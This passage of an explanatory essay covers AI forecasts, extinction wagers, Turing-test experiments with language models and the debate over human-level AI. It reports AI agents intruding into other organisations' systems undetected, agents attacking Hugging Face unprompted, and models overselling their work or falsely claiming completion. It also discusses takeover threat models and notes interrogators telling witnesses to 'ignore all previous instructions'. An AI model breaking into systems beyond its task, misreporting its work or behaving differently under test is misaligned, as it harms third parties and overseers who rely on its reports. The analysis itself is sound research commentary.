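Defenders also argue that the decisive step may come only once, so the theory can't be expected to have a record of successes. Barnett and colleagues doubt there will be such a step. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle ground, where engineers would have many more chances to observe problems, correct them and learn. But some system would still be the first that could take over the world if it tried, and slow progress does not show that it would behave like its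 predecessors.

A theory about a unique event can have well-tested parts. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could test this safely, but Hans Bethe and his colleagues used established physics to calculate that the burning air would lose energy faster than it could produce it. Where measurements were missing, they used deliberately pessimistic guesses. No comparably tested theory explains how an AI's goals arise from training, so the extinction argument depends much more on analogy.

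Lawfare identifies three open questions on which the argument depends: how hard it is to align AI (give it goals that fit what people want), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. People can gather evidence on the first and third questions while they are still safe. The defenders' best reply is therefore that rival theories can imply different predictions about earlier events, but the defenders still have to identify such events.

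### The Olympiad wager

In November 2021 Yudkowsky looked for such an event with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also worries about catastrophe but expects AI to develop more gradually. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six very hard problems for school pupils, and staked their credibility rather than money on the outcome. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold, under the usual time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

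In July 2025 experimental systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The terms were still open to argument, because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. Christiano tried to clear this up in the Manifold discussion of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market would resolve as yes if either man acknowledged a success, and Christiano eventually confirmed it.

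| | An AI wins gold | No AI wins gold |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's probability | 8% | 92% |
| Yudkowsky's probability | 16% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |
| Credit, in bits (the base-2 logarithm of the ratio) | 1 | about 1/8 |

A reader who had trusted the two men equally would therefore now favour Yudkowsky by 67% to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the reader would have favoured Christiano by only 52% to 48%, because both men expected that outcome.

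Even the move to 67% is probably too large. Each man had thought about the question for only a few hours, and when a reader of Christiano's post argued for a ratio of about 1.05, Christiano agreed that 2 to 1 was unreasonable as a general rule. Yudkowsky's forecast also looks less impressive next to the Manifold market. Early on, one trader bet the market's price down from 58% to 40%, but even 40% is 2.5 times Yudkowsky's 16%, a larger ratio than his 2 to 1 over Christiano.

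Christiano had also forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. He counted the sixth problem as the hardest, unless it was algebra and the third was combinatorics, in which case he counted the third. That exception applied in 2024, when Google's AlphaProof solved the sixth problem but not the third. In 2025 no AI solved the sixth. Christiano was therefore right under his own rule, but Yudkowsky had given no probability to compare with his.

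Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad revealed little about new abilities. The five problems that AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved.

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, a very abrupt jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3. A hard takeoff would leave people less time to correct mistakes, so the result is slight evidence for the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. It does not show what goals a superintelligence would have, because systems with harmless goals and systems with deadly ones could be equally good at number theory.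 The likelihood ratio on that question is therefore about 1.

The two men also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could risk his credibility on a bold prediction. They found no clear-cut disagreement that would be settled in time, which gives Barnett and colleagues' charge some support. The best candidate was whether the world economy would double within four years before the world ended, which Yudkowsky thought was likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano thought there was more than a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Such a boom, with people still in control, would count against Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden end. But for Yudkowsky to win, they would have to wait until 2045 or agree that the end was already close.

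### Wagers on extinction

A pessimist cannot collect on an ordinary bet that everyone will die. Some bettors therefore have the optimist pay at the start and the pessimist repay a larger sum if people survive. Yudkowsky made a small bet of this kind with the economist Bryan Caplan, and in 2024 Gregory Colbourn and Vasco Grilo made a larger one. Colbourn supports PauseAI, a campaign to halt AI development, and Grilo gave it €10,000. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation Grilo chooses, €20,000 adjusted for inflation.

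Whether the bet is a good deal for Colbourn depends on what it would cost him to borrow the money elsewhere, because he would not repay a bank after human extinction either. If he could borrow €10,000 at 10% a year above inflation, he would owe about €14,200 after the bet's 3.67 years if people survived, and nothing if they did not. The loan would be cheaper than the bet whether he thought extinction had a 1% chance or a 90% chance. The two would cost the same only if the interest rate were about 21% a year above inflation. A 50% chance of extinction therefore does not make the bet fair, even though his expected repayment would then be €10,000.

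Colbourn had reasons to prefer the bet anyway. He had no stable income, so banks would not lend to him, and loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% and put his collateral at risk. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. In that case, selling €10,000 of them to fund PauseAI would have cost him more than the bet, even if he thought extinction impossible. The terms therefore reflect his access to money more than his beliefs. He said he wanted to show publicly how serious he was and to get money to PauseAI while it could still make a difference.

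Grilo's side of the bet also had little to do with extinction. He expected shares to earn 5% a year above inflation, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised €20,000 on average, and he expected to receive 90%. He estimated the risk of extinction at one in ten million per year, so the 10% he didn't expect to receive was about 270,000 times the risk of extinction over the period.

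The same considerations dominated a 2026 negotiation under Barnett and colleagues' essay. A pessimist suggested taking $1,000 immediately and repaying $2,000 plus interest in 2035. Grilo calculated that shares might grow by a factor of 1.92 over those nine years, and guessed that he had a 75% chance of getting his money back. Dividing 1.92 by 0.75 gives 2.56, so he asked for three times his stake. The pessimist then explained that he had meant the repayment to rise with investment returns, and Grilo offered to accept double his stake multiplied by the growth of global shares.

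Collateral would remove the risk of default, but a pessimist who locks up €20,000 to guarantee repayment of €10,000 has less money to use before the end than if he had never bet. Bets on earlier events, such as whether an AI will be operating independently of human control by 2030, would avoid this problem because money should still be useful when they are settled.

The stated probabilities are more informative than the stakes. Colbourn put the chance of extinction by the deadline at a little under 50%, and Grilo put it at almost zero. If people are still alive at the end of 2027, the likelihood ratio will be nearly 2 to 1 in Grilo's favour. Nobody could record extinction, so any forecast of certain extinction by a given date will have failed if someone is alive to score it. This does not make the scoring unfair, because Colbourn's view makes survival less likely than Grilo's does.

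### Could gradual correction fail a test?

Barnett and colleagues think developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the faults that appear. They cite how much more controllable language models became from GPT-1 to GPT-5. *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* goes further, arguing that alignment is basically happening already because models have stayed nice and somewhat naive as they got smarter. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that alignment is improving but not fast enough, and that dishonesty and cheating for reward remain unsolved.

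The claim that gradual correction will suffice rules out no more outcomes than the claim it opposes. It has no deadline, and its supporters can treat any fault that people survive as something to fix in the next version. Only a catastrophe beyond correction would clearly refute it. It also relies on the good behaviour of weaker systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares discount as evidence. Transformer quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike as saying that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not really superhuman.

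Supporters could make the claim testable by specifying what successful correction requires. At a minimum, developers must notice serious faults in time to act, and their repairs must still work in more capable systems.

In 2026, developers did not always notice their models' faults in time. *The perilous state of frontier AI* describes three intrusions by Anthropic's models into other organisations' systems, the earliest of which began in April. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations detected them as they happened. Anthropic found them months later, when OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to search its logs. Two of the three organisations never identified the break-in. Barnett and colleagues could answer that Anthropic did eventually find the fault and could then correct it, but they would need to say how long a delay would prevent successful correction.

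There is less evidence about repairs. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is one researcher's experience, and a measured rate of such faults would be a better test. If the rate fell with each generation, even on the longest tasks the newest systems could attempt, that would support the case for gradual correction. If it stopped falling, or fell only when systems recognised they were being tested, that would count against it. Barnett and colleagues specify no such rate, so their claim does not yet meet the standard they set for Yudkowsky and Soares.

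## Language models in the Turing test

Most of the forecasts above concern systems that nobody has built yet, but people can question existing ones today. In 1950, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, proposed judging machines by questioning them.

### Turing's game

Turing began with a game for three people who communicate only in writing. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator questions both to find out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version most researchers now use, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

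Turing meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reads him as describing how people would come to judge a machine intelligent, not as offering a way to detect intelligence. But Turing did think that passing would count as evidence of thought, because we judge that other people think from what they say and do, and he saw no reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

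Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined a judge who would follow up on the answers. In his example, an examiner asks a candidate who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one.

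He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast for about the year 2000, not the criterion for passing. The organisers of a 2014 event treated it as the criterion when they announced a pass by "Eugene Goostman", a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) suspect that the boy's age and nationality made the judges more tolerant of his poor conversation. The forecast came true late, in the online game "Human or Not?", which more than 1.5 million people played. Players who faced a bot recognised it only 60% of the time, though they had two minutes instead of five.

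### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA that could hold a conversation without any knowledge of the world. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns the patient's statements into questions. ELIZA found the highest-ranked keyword in each message and used one of that keyword's patterns to split the message into parts. It then copied some of those parts into one of the pattern's ready-made replies.

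In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a woman typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here". ELIZA discarded "well", since no keyword came before the comma. It changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", copied everything after the keyword into a reply beginning with "your", and answered "Your boyfriend made you come here". When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to a sentence it had stored earlier. Near the end of the conversation, ELIZA found no keyword in the woman's last remark, so it returned to her stored sentence and asked whether the remark had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come, which looks like a therapist's insight.

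The woman read meaning into the exchange herself, much as the people who questioned Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, unknowingly gave him the answers. A therapist was a good role to choose because a therapist can ask about a boyfriend without seeming not to know what a boyfriend is.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that very short exposures to ELIZA could induce "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people, a remark Bergstrom and West quote in *Turing Tests and Bullshit Benchmarks*. Researchers now call the tendency to read thought and feeling into simple programs the ELIZA effect. It can occur even when people know they are talking to a program, as the secretary did.

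### A head-to-head test

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported that a machine had passed the three-party game for the first time. Their participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, typically about eight messages in each conversation, and then decided which one was human.

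The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA. All three language models received a basic prompt that told them they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. It also included some background about the game and recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also given a persona to play. The table shows how often interrogators mistook each machine for the human in 1,023 games.

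| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA served as a check that the interrogators were not simply guessing. They were right about it 77% of the time, well above the 50% that guessing would give. Still, that is only seven points above the 70% that Turing had predicted for 2000. Since a program from 1966 came this close, his forecast set a low bar.

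Few interrogators questioned the witness as closely as Turing's examiner did. The peer-reviewed version of *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports small talk in 61% of games and questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though perhaps only the better interrogators thought of doing this. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst.

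### What the persona changed

GPT-4.5's score doubled, from 36% to 73%, when it was given the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, writes very short replies and doesn't know much. The persona did not make the model any better at reasoning, so the extra 37 points must measure how well its manner matched what interrogators expected of a person.

The models succeeded partly by hiding their ability. A witness's failure to know something was one of the reasons that most often led interrogators to the right verdict. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. Turing had expected this, and wrote that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic errors.

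A verdict of "human" can reveal very little about ability. GPT-4o writes working programs and translates between dozens of languages, while ELIZA rearranges pronouns. Yet interrogators took GPT-4o for the human 21% of the time and ELIZA 23%. The verdict's likelihood ratio for GPT-4o over ELIZA is therefore about 0.9, so it barely distinguishes the two. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported an earlier experiment in which ELIZA outscored GPT-3.5. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because they thought an AI would never be so rude.

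Jones and Bergen deny that the prompt undermines the pass, because every program needs instructions and developers could train the persona into the model. They are right that the machine passed. Staying in character through an unscripted conversation also took skill, and no set of instructions would let ELIZA do the same. They also argue, less convincingly, that a model cannot win by superficial tricks alone because it must seem more human than half of the real people. The real people were not trying to play a slangy 19-year-old, and might have scored better if they had.

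Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games. If the two witnesses had been indistinguishable, interrogators would have been right about half the time. Reversing all their verdicts would have correctly identified the human in 73% of games, so the conversations contained plenty of information about which witness was human, but the interrogators misinterpreted it.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, measured the information in a text that distinguishes AI from human writing separately from people's ability to use it. More than 3,800 people each read a short story and two answers to a question about a character's state of mind, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. A simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones 92.5% of the time. People's scores correspond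 to roughly 55–65% accuracy. Many people treated a long answer as a sign of AI, which worked for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5.

These were single answers, not conversations, and nobody had told GPT-5 to disguise itself. But they show that a machine can fool people without writing as people do. Detecting a machine also proves little about its comprehension. Extra commas gave GPT-5 away, but Zhao and colleagues had used only answers that showed a correct understanding of the story.

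### Longer games and other judges

Because five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses at once, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and games that lasted exactly fifteen minutes. Each conversation ran to about 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time helped them recognise ELIZA, but they still did no better than chance against the language models. GPT-5 may have scored lower than GPT-4.5 because the games were longer or because it is a different model.

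In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 a Turing test in Finnish, expecting it to fail because models train on much less Finnish than English. They set no time limit. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided. Sixteen judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, but only 2 of the 23 assessments they made on that basis were correct.

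ChatGPT had also written its own persona, after the researchers described the experiment and asked for a suitable prompt. The models tested in San Diego had failed to find a convincing manner from the basic prompt alone, so this suggests that newer models can work out what will seem human when asked. The researchers did help by matching the length of ChatGPT's answers to the human's. The test was also so small that judges who would be right two-thirds of the time in the long run could have produced the same result. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the typical judge asked only five questions.

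Temtsin and colleagues also set no time limit but obtained the opposite result. Their interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average. The researchers suspect that models passed earlier tests because the games were short. The fifteen-minute replication makes this unlikely, and a simpler explanation is that they tested an older model with a less convincing persona. Their prompt asked for formal language, which people expect from an AI, and frequent grammatical errors.

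The most useful part of their study is the original game with a man and a woman, which almost nobody else has played. Interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games, so the men misled them 57% of the time. Turing asked whether a machine could do as well as the man, and GPT-5's 59% would just meet that standard if the two groups of interrogators were equally good.

Machines are still easier to recognise in speech than in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a Turing test with spoken dialogues in which human judges gave the correct answer about 73% of the time.

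### Block's table and Shieber's answer

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a flawless pass would not prove intelligence. He imagined programmers writing out every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and storing the list in a machine. The list would be finite because people can type only so many characters in that time. After each message from the judge, the machine would find a conversation on the list that begins with the exchange so far and send the next line. It would pass any one-hour test, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies as well as on the replies themselves.

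Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, answered in 2007 that Block's machine is logically possible but could not exist in our universe, because its table, which needs an entry for everything the judge might say, would be too large. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of texts a judge might plausibly have typed. After 400 characters, or about 70 words, there are roughly 2^400 such texts, or 10^120. One physicist estimated that the observable universe could store about that many bits.

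In the fifteen-minute games, an interrogator sent each witness about 11 messages. If these averaged 40 characters, the table would be too big to fit in the universe. A five-minute game, with four such messages, would need about 10^48 entries, far more than any computer could store.

A smaller table might pass a short test by luck, but it would be very unlikely to pass a long one. Shieber borrowed the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which a questioner keeps asking unpredictable questions until the chance of answering them all by luck is negligible. If a table covered half of what a judge might say next, it would get through ten unpredictable messages about once in a thousand tries. Passing a long test is therefore overwhelming evidence against such a table, though it doesn't provide the logical certainty that Block demanded.

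However, the proof is strong only if judges ask questions that the builders of a lookup table would not have expected. Most interrogators in San Diego made small talk, and a modest stock of replies can cover many questions about someone's job and weekend.

### What a pass leaves open

Language models do not work like Block's table. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion numbers, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. It is much too small to have stored all that text, so it must have extracted patterns that let it answer messages nobody has sent before. But these could be patterns in how people talk rather than the general ability that Turing's judges were supposed to look for. Jones and Bergen suggest that questions about experiences such as falling in love or the weather were so easy for the models because a great many people have written about them.

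Training on human text is the most important rival explanation to general capability because it predicts the same fluent conversation. A language model can use other people's accounts to convincingly describe a childhood it never had. The imitation may be weaker where there are few accounts to draw on. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

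Bergstrom and West go further and say that language models pass by generating plausible text without comprehension. They also say that these models can't think problems through logically, which is hard to maintain now that AI systems have won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The Turing test did not supply that evidence, and a model that can't prove theorems might be as good at small talk as one that can. The 73% result was therefore among the weaker evidence in a 2026 *Nature* article arguing that language models already have human-level intelligence.

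A conversation could provide better evidence if the judges tested the witness harder. Rapaport takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A friendly judge wants to know whether the exchange feels normal, and training on human text is enough to make it so. A probing judge could invent a board game, explain its rules and ask the witness to find a flaw in them. Turing's game allows this, and a machine without some general ability would be much less likely to succeed. However, an answer that was too good would reveal that the witness was a machine.

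### The wager on 2029 and the Metaculus question

Two well-known forecasts used the Turing test as a milestone long before any language model passed one. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass by the end of 2029. Each staked $10,000, and the money will go to the winner's chosen charity. Kapor argued that much of what people draw on in conversation comes from living in a body, and that a machine could not learn it by reading.

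The terms are far stricter than any published experiment. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, by text, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer must meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges label it human.
2. Its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

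The wager remains open because passing a five- or fifteen-minute test does not satisfy these rules. Two hours gives each judge time for dozens of follow-up questions, so a persona that works by saying little would be hard to sustain. Even with long interviews, a machine that nobody could tell from the people might rank below two of them by chance, and with only three judges, a few odd opinions could decide the wager.

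Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, asks when the first "weakly general AI" will be publicly known. Its resolution criterion requires a single system to do four things, and to be integrated enough to explain what it is doing:

| Condition | What the reported passes leave open |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal | The contest last took place in 2019, so someone must decide which tests are equivalent |
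| Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what pronouns refer to | Little, since language models reached 90% on the original set around 2019 |
| Beat 75% of candidates on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Models trained on the web have probably read many more than ten |
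| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | A conversation provides no evidence about this |

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest whose silver medal required a machine to fool half of the judges in the three-party game. GPT-5 did that in San Diego, but the same system must also meet the forecasting question's other conditions. One missing result therefore keeps the question open, just as one failed condition would have lost deBoer his bet. In late July 2026, the combined forecast was that the question would resolve in August 2028.

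The SAT condition could keep the question open for reasons largely unrelated to ability. GPT-4 scored well on the mathematics section in 2023, but its developers could not easily show that it had trained on fewer than ten SAT papers. The limit is meant to exclude memorised answers, and a newly written exam would do this better.

A capable system can also fail the conversation condition. Developers generally train their chatbots to admit to being AI, and a system that did so would lose every game, however well it did on the other three conditions.

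## The claim that language models already have human-level intelligence

Some academics think general intelligence has already arrived, though forecasters on Metaculus did not expect even a "weakly general" AI until 2028. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that today's large language models have it by reasonable standards. The four are Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher; Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist; David Danks, who works in philosophy and data science; and Leon Bergen, a linguist (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests). Many readers disputed the article's subtitle, "The evidence is clear".

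### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes their fuller version, "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in many fields, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within each. Chen and colleagues set no exact threshold, which they think would be arbitrary, and use clear cases to show what is sufficient. For example, they count people as generally intelligent but not a pocket calculator, even though it multiplies quickly.

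They also list what general intelligence does not require. According to Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, a system need not be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or surpass human ability. They then sort the evidence into three levels:

| Level | What a system must do | Verdict of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Read, write and hold an adequate conversation | Met |
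| Expert | Win gold at Olympiads, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about practical and creative matters | Met |
| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since very few people do |

Like Turing, Chen and colleagues want to judge machines as we judge one another. If a physics student solves problems she has not seen before, explains her steps and spots a mistake in the textbook, the best explanation is that she understands the subject, since memorising could hardly produce all three. Chen and colleagues apply this reasoning, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation, to language models. They also point out that we credit most people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

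Chen and colleagues answer several objections well. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training text without understanding them. Chen and colleagues reply that a parrot should fail on genuinely new problems, and that models have solved some. Critics also complain that models confidently state falsehoods. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too, and that nobody concludes from this that people lack intelligence.

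Their reply to the objection that language models lack bodies is less consistent. They point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. In the Daily Nous discussion *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story objected that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it "an anthropocentric bias" to include the human tasks that need a body.

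Another commenter there, Will Conner, thought that a generally intelligent system might have to form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues had compared language models to the oracle at Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a target nobody had given them. The agents were still working on a task people had set, but some systems evidently choose their own intermediate goals. This objection is therefore weaker than it was in February.

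Chen and colleagues are least convincing on learning. A child picks up a word from a few examples, whereas a language model needs vast amounts of text. They answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but general capability includes success at unfamiliar tasks, and a player who needs ten years to learn each game will do badly at a new one. Chollet argues, as summarised in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), that with enough training data developers can make a system skilled at a task without giving it any general ability to reason.

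### People and machines as black boxes

The article treats a person and a language model alike, as black boxes that we judge by their outputs. Vannacci (2026) called this symmetry "fictitious" in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci argues at greater length that when we attribute intelligence to a person, we have no other adequate explanation of what the person does. We do have one for a language model, since we know that developers optimised it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. On this view, inferring intelligence as well would require evidence of behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully account for.

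Vannacci is right that we know how developers train these models. But "predicting the next token" describes the task they trained the network to do and doesn't explain how the network does it. To predict the next line of a worked solution to a new equation, a system may have to solve the equation. Similarly, natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but that doesn't explain away our ability to do algebra.

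No machine could pass Vannacci's test, either. Everything a language model writes is a series of predicted tokens, so no answer, however good, could go beyond that mechanism. People would also fail the test if neuroscientists completely explained the brain.

In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one reader cited "induction heads", small circuits that Anthropic's researchers found in language models. When a word appears for the second time, such a circuit looks back to its first appearance and predicts the word that followed it. Because the circuit follows a procedure, though a very simple one, rather than recalling a stored phrase, it can handle pairs of words that never occurred together in training. If a text pairs an invented name with an invented job, for example, the circuit can supply the job when the name comes up again.

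Some sceptics at Leiter Reports argued that language models only interpolate (fill gaps between examples they have seen) and cannot extrapolate beyond them. The reader who cited induction heads answered that when each example has very many features, almost any new one lies outside the range of the old ones. For instance, if a system has seen 1,000 examples, each described by 1,000 independent numbers, a new example has a 2 in 1,001 chance (about 0.2%) of falling outside the earlier range on any given number, but about an 86% chance of doing so on at least one. By this standard, nearly everything a language model does is extrapolation, so sceptics need a more precise definition before they can use the word to predict what models will never do.

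The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of Vannacci's argument at Daily Nous. He wrote that inference to the best explanation should use all available information, including who or what produced the behaviour. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance isn't enough if she knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. Engineers have spent years making text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so such text is weaker evidence of thought when it comes from a machine.

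Like Block, Maudlin concludes that output alone could never show that a machine is intelligent, since a huge look-up table could produce the same output. He considers the table's impossible size irrelevant, but it matters a lot when judging how likely a machine is to be intelligent. An observer who suspects imitation can choose a test that imitation would probably fail.

Salvaggio comes close to accepting this. He thinks it is circular to judge machines by signs of thought that their designers trained them to display, and he would say that a model that passes the bar exam only behaves as if it knows the law. But he concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes, because code either runs or doesn't. The same is true of any task whose result people can check without being swayed by how it sounds.

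In a published reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of AGI. The term originally meant robust and flexible competence in many environments, including new ones, and they think high scores on known tests do not establish this. In their best example, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when evidence was limited, people tended to withhold judgement while the models still answered confidently. The similar ratings therefore came from different processes, and the difference was measurable in their behaviour.

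Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that is itself a forecast, and slow adoption could keep the gain small however capable the systems are.

*Turing cycles* questions the title of the *Nature* article, arguing that human-level intelligence consists of many intertwined abilities and that language models may have it in one sense but not in another. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better benchmark scores do not show that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks test only some of them. Whether language models are generally intelligent therefore depends partly on which abilities accompany their fluency.

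### Language and thought in people

In people, language and reasoning normally develop together, but brain damage can impair one without the other. Aphasia is the loss of language, usually after a stroke. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and her colleagues tested three men whose aphasia had left them unable to use grammar to work out who did what in a sentence such as "the lion killed the man". They could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve sums with brackets, which also depend on order and structure. Other people with severe aphasia have passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding what someone else believes. Brain scans of healthy people fit these results, since the areas that respond to reading or listening respond little to arithmetic or logic puzzles.

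The three men show that an adult can go on reasoning when the language system barely works. They had learned arithmetic before their strokes, so their cases are not evidence that a child could learn it without language.

The opposite separation, in which reasoning is impaired but speech stays fluent, is more relevant to judging a fluent machine. In a 2018 study of 80 people with brain damage, Alexandra Woolgar and her colleagues found that damage to a network of frontal and parietal areas predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but damage to the language areas did not. A person can therefore become worse at solving problems while still speaking well. Complete separation in this direction is harder to find. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually causes intellectual disability, often talk fluently and once seemed a perfect example,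 but later studies found that their grammar was weaker than it sounded. Fluent speech therefore remains fairly good evidence, in people, of some ability to reason.

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied this research to machines in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). They distinguish formal linguistic competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from functional competence (using language to do things in the world). Choosing "are" in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" takes formal competence, while knowing where the keys will be after someone carries the table into the garden takes functional competence. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. They found that language models were close to human level in formal competence but patchy in functional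 competence. They warned against inferring good thinking from good language, and against concluding from bad thinking that a model has not really learned the language.

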